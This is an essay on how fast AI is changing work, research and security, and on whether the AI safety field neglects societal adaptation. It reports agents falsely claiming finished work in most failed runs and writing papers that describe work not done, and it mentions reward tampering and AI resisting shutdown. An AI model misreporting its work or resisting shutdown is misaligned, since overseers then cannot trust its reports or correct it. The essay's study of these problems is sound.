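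In September, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 50% more than ChatGPT had a year earlier. But that total counts a pupil who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Working hours are a better measure of use, although they are also becoming less reliable because an agent can work through the night without taking up any of its owner's time. If AI assisted 10 per cent of working hours and made each a quarter more productive, output per hour would rise by 2.5 per cent, which economists could easily miss if it happened over several years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building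 data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but this is the effect of investment in AI rather than of its use.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, since most of the work is conversation and much of it is scripted. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak. That is about 2 per cent a year, slow enough for many employers to manage by not replacing people who leave. Workers adapt too. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who leave find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, but these jobs usually pay less, and AI may affect them next.

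Slow change in total employment can hide faster change for some workers. AI Forecast Ledger's news digest, *The Wire* (2026), reported on a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19 per cent in fields affected by AI. A firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so its total staff would fall only gradually at first. If entry-level employment keeps falling, people's control of AI could also weaken, because the human supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor rely on usually learn a job by starting at the bottom.

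Firms have also found it harder to replace people than to buy agents. Meta abandoned a plan that would have cut some teams by 60 per cent. Another study in the same digest, reported by AI Forecast Ledger in October, found that programmers with coding agents write more code but don't finish more software, because reviewers cannot keep up. The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change in the wider economy. We can infer little from it about how soon a criminal can use a new capability, or about laboratories that use AI to build better AI.

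### Can agents do the research?

In November OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further improvement needs a larger increase in computing than the last. Something has clearly changed, but the same curve could result from AI agents doing research, better data or a person's good idea, so it cannot show how much of the research AI now does.

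The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November, relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

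Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had about six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further computing for experiments. One question was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

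The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faults in rented computers without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might have warned of unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

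Several of the people who ran the test, including Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner, had already argued that societies will have time to adapt or should plan to use that time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues published their records and got similar failures when they repeated one task with an OpenAI model. Two papers are still a very small sample.

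Other tests have given similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that method's gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 papers following up the work of scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave figures that contradicted the agent's records.

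False reports of success are a problem for adaptation as well as for research, because people have to catch them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with the agent saying the work was complete. An organisation that relied on such agents for its defences would need people to check nearly everything, and the study of programmers suggests that checking is already the bottleneck.

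Laboratories can progress rapidly even while agents fail these tests. Suppose engineering takes up 70 per cent of a laboratory's research time and open-ended judgement takes up 30 per cent. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the same research takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of the time, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 3.3 times as fast. If judgement takes up only 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 20 times. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. That share matters more than any agent's score, and outsiders can hardly measure it. Udinmwen reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models.

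Judgement may also be easier to train than it looks. The AI reviewers that the agents used to assess their drafts noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. A developer could use such a reviewer to train better researchers, provided it can recognise good work. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

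Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended tasks. AI's recent solutions to important open problems in mathematics fit this pattern, since others can check a proof. But Metaculus's forecasting contests give a reason not to assume that any such gap will last. Professional forecasters were clearly ahead of AI in the second quarter of 2025, and by the following spring their lead had almost gone.

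In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk given in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the idea of AI as a normal technology holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. That exception covers the case in dispute, so someone who accepts it can agree with everything Narayanan says about diffusion and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2027. Narayanan also said that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is plausible for the reasons that call centres illustrate, but people could keep their jobs for years and still have too little time to secure a power grid.

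### Replacing weak keys

Cryptography is an unusually clear case because both the attack and the defence can be dated. An RSA key, which protects messages and proves identity online, contains a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages or impersonate the key's owner. The record for publicly factoring an RSA challenge number, set in 2020, was 829 bits. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents broke that record twice in 16 days (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, 2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on otherwise idle graphics processors, without inventing any new mathematics.

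The best publicly known method for factoring a number *N* on ordinary computers takes time roughly proportional to e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^⅓ × (ln ln *N*)^⅔). The table uses this formula to compare the records with 1,024 bits, once the normal key length.

| Length of number | Publicly factored | Computing needed (829 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
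| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | Not yet | about 200 |

Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much computing as the latest record took. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set that record, warned that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors.

Progress had been much slower before. From December 2009 to February 2020, the record rose from 768 bits to 829, about 6 bits a year. At that pace, it would have reached 896 bits around 2031 and 1,024 in the early 2050s. The owner of a water pump with a 1,024-bit key might reasonably have planned to replace the pump before then.

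Most of the internet took about ten years to replace its 1,024-bit cryptographic keys, even though experts agreed on the danger and longer keys were already available. In 2005 the American standards agency NIST advised federal agencies to stop relying on 1,024-bit keys after 2010. It later allowed some uses until the end of 2013, and the makers of the Firefox browser were still withdrawing trust from old 1,024-bit certificates in 2014 and 2015. The replacement succeeded because the warning came two decades before many organisations could break such keys.

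Few dangers from AI will come with 20 years' notice. If defenders had learned of this weakness only in September, attackers had needed a year to exploit it, and replacement had again taken ten years, people would have been exposed for nine years. Today's defenders would probably be quicker. Many websites now renew their certificates automatically every few months, so a decision by a handful of browser makers can reach millions of sites within a year. But however good AI becomes at finding old keys and writing repairs, a pump that nobody can update remotely will still need a visit from an engineer, and no repair can protect messages that somebody recorded years ago and can now decrypt.

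The case shows that a few organisations can act very quickly when they control the updates, which is encouraging for adaptation. But it is discouraging that agents made about eleven years of expected progress in one month by making better use of software that anyone could download. A forecaster who watched only for new mathematical ideas would have missed this progress.

### Measurements that would decide the dispute

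Some of the most useful measurements would repeat existing tests with larger samples and newer models. Others would need data that only AI companies or the owners of vulnerable systems have.

| Measurement | Result that would suggest people have time | Result that would suggest they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Bots against teams of professionals on about 1,300 geopolitical questions | Scores stay near zero | Bots lead by several points |
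| Agents' papers on unpublished research questions, graded by the original authors | Rejections continue with each new model | Authors begin to accept the papers |
| Speed of a laboratory's research with and without its newest model | The gain levels off | The gain grows with each model |
| Share of working hours with AI, plus work that agents do unattended | A steady rise over many years | A sharp rise within a year or two |
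| Time to finish a repair, compared with the time before attackers can exploit the weakness | Repairs usually finish first | Attackers usually arrive first |

The comparison within laboratories would be the most informative. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using its newest model and teams using last year's, then have researchers judge the results without knowing which model each team had used. If the newer model saved a week on engineering but the projects still took as long to reach a useful finding, judgement would be the bottleneck. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether that bottleneck was easing. Companies have reason to keep such results secret, so outsiders would probably need the kind of access that Amodei proposes for evaluators inside AI companies.

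An average repair time would be a misleading measure of defences. If 95 per cent of power stations fix a weakness within a month and the rest take five years, the average is about four months, but attackers can target the unrepaired stations for years. Governments should therefore measure how long the slowest important operators take, and compare that with the time before an attack becomes cheap to carry out.

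## Has the field neglected adaptation?

Critics say that AI safety researchers have mostly neglected adaptation work, such as finding the power stations that are slowest to repair their systems and helping them do it. Gruetzemacher writes that the literature on losing control of AI deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* says that safety scholarship in general tries to make harm less likely and pays less attention to helping society absorb it.

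Whether the field has neglected adaptation, as critics claim, depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Suppose a country has 50 people who train AI models to refuse fraudulent requests, and 5,000 who run email filters, teach office staff to spot scams and investigate fraud. If only the 50 count, nobody in the field works on adaptation, but if everyone who reduces harm from AI counts, 99 per cent of the field does.

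Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the wider definition, which counts a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They find this definition simple and appealing, but it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubts that anyone can define the community precisely, comparing it to play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last.

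### The quarrel with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased hiring software, mass collection of personal data and the mistreatment of workers. Many complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues also report the complaint that safety researchers have been better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential positions.

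Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without good arguments, and that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring this danger may be futile. Some also deny that they get more than their share of resources. Engineers add that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to guide model training.

Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard nearly any spending on preventing it as too much, so the two sides could agree on how much is spent and still disagree about what is neglected.

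This dispute overlaps only partly with the one about adaptation. Ethics researchers study how employers, courts and hospitals use AI, which anyone who wants those institutions to adapt needs to know. But many of their remedies, such as less biased training data, change the model rather than the institutions. And some adaptation work, such as stockpiling medicines in case AI helps someone make a biological weapon, prepares for catastrophes that many ethics researchers think get too much attention.

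### A community with its own institutions

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that four of the narrower safety community's activities reinforce one another and have created a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These activities are online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The community's members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

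They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate AI's future. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. At each step, the reading and advice come from people with much the same concerns.

Grants helped to create this path. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large grants to people and organisations in the community. The fund collapsed later that year, but the community survived. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists university groups, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the research training programme MATS among the projects that Coefficient Giving has funded.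 A single funder could therefore have supported the student's campus group, career advice and training. Dai writes in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that 80,000 Hours recommended technical alignment research and engineering as the most valuable career path.

This account convincingly explains why people in the community would think of alignment first. It cannot show what share of all safety work they do, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out other communities. Frazier stresses that the safety community is international and includes lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. But he counts people who have never called themselves members, and people from different professions can still share an outlook if they read the same forums.

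### What the papers are about

Published research looks much broader. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the resulting 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation or nuclear power.

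The review shows that safety research covers more than takeover, but it offers little evidence that the field works on adaptation. New algorithms were the most common contribution, followed by simulations of safer agents. The method would also have missed much adaptation work, because "resilience" was not among the safety terms and the reviewers excluded papers specific to one area of application. For example, a study of how hospitals should cope when a diagnostic tool fails might not have been counted. The review also did not cover the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so the two studies describe largely different groups of people.

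A larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and classified the risks and remedies. Ethics papers contained much more about AI's present effects on labour and the environment, and about how people can challenge automated decisions. Ethics researchers also often involved the people affected, which safety researchers almost never did.

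Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the safety remedies into eight types, including interpretability, robustness and forecasting. None is mainly about changing society, although one includes standards and monitoring for systems already in use. One of the nine types of ethics remedy covers matters such as public understanding of AI and working conditions, but ethics papers concentrate on fairness and bias. Counting ethics as part of safety would make the field look less one-sided, but adaptation would still be a small part of it.

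The two literatures share some subjects, including misuse, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be because AI writing tools are making scientific prose more uniform.

Researchers in safety and ethics mix less than the two subjects do. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if the specialists on each side had chosen partners at random.

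That figure exaggerates the separation somewhat, since 51 per cent of the same authors had published work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. In any case, none of the 12 conferences is in economics, public health or emergency planning, where many people who work on adaptation would publish.

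### The state of the defences

Another way to look for neglect is to ask how well prepared societies are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section on resilience that describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against AI, and many of the examples come from floods, epidemics and other shocks unrelated to AI.

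A defence can be untested because nobody has paid for the test or because the danger is too new. Governments could rule out the first explanation by running more drills. Some caution about spending is also sensible, since a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as defenders.

The 2026 edition added resilience but left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other bodies so that it could concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. These subjects include several of the ethics community's main concerns. The 2025 edition did address all four, although Roytburg and Miller complain that it largely neglected bias and fairness.

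### Money and staff

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two grant programmes at the UK AI Security Institute. Its Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. It offers researchers up to £1 million each. The institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems are worth up to £200,000 each and £4 million in all, so alignment received nearly seven times as much. Some of the difference reflects the priorities of the Alignment Project's partners, which include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

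Adding other funders changes the picture. The table combines figures from Bengio and colleagues and from Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Alignment research | £27 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety research, 2025 call | $40 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Protecting societal systems | Up to £4 million |
| OpenAI | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity | $50 million |
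| Anthropic | Research and policy on AI's economic effects | $10 million |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Societal Resilience Fund | $2 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience | $25 billion pledged |

The three company commitments come to $62 million, more than Coefficient Giving's call for technical research. The foundation's pledge could exceed everything else in the table, depending on how much of it goes to resilience. Even 1 per cent of it would be $250 million, about twice the $110–130 million that EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* gives for all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024.

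The labels are also unreliable. A course in using chatbots may count as resilience even if it wouldn't help anyone during a power cut. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* warns that technology companies already use the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation, and that it can shift responsibility to the people who have to adjust. Some money labelled "technical safety" also supports adaptation. Longterm Wiki reports that 68 per cent of Coefficient Giving's roughly $50 million of safety spending in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which defenders can use as early warnings.

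Grant figures also leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams and what banks, hospitals and governments spend on security. Both sums are probably much larger than the grants.

The imbalance looks smaller in staff numbers. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* cites an estimate by Stephen McAleese that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical roles. EA Crux Project puts annual growth at 21 per cent for technical staff and 30 per cent for non-technical staff. At those rates, non-technical staff would be the majority within three years. But plenty of non-technical work, such as drafting rules for frontier laboratories, has little to do with adaptation.

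### Why alignment might attract more support

Bengio and colleagues suggest that people underinvest in resilience because its benefits are widely spread. If a national system for reporting AI failures cost $10 million and saved each of 1,000 hospitals $50,000, the benefits would be five times the cost. But no hospital would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the others paid. Defences also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

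Preventing an AI takeover would also benefit everyone, whoever paid for it. Widely shared benefits can therefore explain why alignment and adaptation both get too little money, but not why alignment gets more.

Dai suggests that much alignment work is "product development in disguise". RLHF makes a chatbot give answers that people like, so a company can recover the cost through sales. Dai compares it to the focus groups that marketing departments have long used. The UK government makes a similar commercial case for the Alignment Project, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust.

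This explains well why preference learning is popular, but it works less well for research on models that deceive their developers. Commercial pressure can even work against alignment, as Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 suggests. Some adaptation is also profitable, since security firms sell email filters and fraud detection. The market is much less likely to provide public goods such as shared incident reports or medical stockpiles.

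Alignment also suits small technical teams. Dai points out that once researchers define the problem as intent alignment, they can make progress on it by technical means. A few people with a downloaded model can test an idea in weeks, while securing a power grid takes operators, regulators and years of negotiation. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* says governance researchers concentrate on frontier laboratories partly because governments can track the computing power that the largest models need, whereas almost any company can deploy an agent. Once a community organises around such problems, its training programmes produce more people to work on them. Longterm Wiki says the field's recruitment already favours researchers over policy and operations staff.

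Another possibility is that other professions do adaptation work under different names, so a count of AI safety papers would miss it. The American defence research agency DARPA funds TRACTOR, a project that translates old software from the programming language C into Rust to remove a common class of security flaws. Browser makers also adapted when they stopped trusting 1,024-bit keys, years before AI agents made those keys easier to attack.

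This probably explains much of the apparent neglect of fraud, cyberattacks and disease, for which societies already have experts and budgets. It explains much less about dangers that no one is responsible for. Emergency planners know how to handle a power cut, but none has dealt with an AI system that resists being switched off. Gruetzemacher's complaint concerns this kind of incident, so it is better founded than the general charge. But he also lists several recent plans for responding to a loss of control, and says that most of the directly relevant work appeared within the past year.

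### Is alignment underfunded too?

Defenders of alignment research dispute the suggestion that it is well funded. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the government announced the Alignment Project. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues. By EA Crux Project's estimate, philanthropists spent less than 40 cents on AI safety of every kind that year for each $100 of that investment. Including company spending on alignment would raise the figure, but that spending would have to be very large to change the comparison much.

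The reply is fair, so critics can ask for more adaptation work without asking for less alignment research. One per cent of that year's investment would have been $339 million, enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety and still leave more than $200 million for resilience. But a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two, and skilled people and ministers' time are harder to increase than money. A government that can pass only one AI law this year, for example, has to decide whether to regulate the laboratories or prepare the hospitals.
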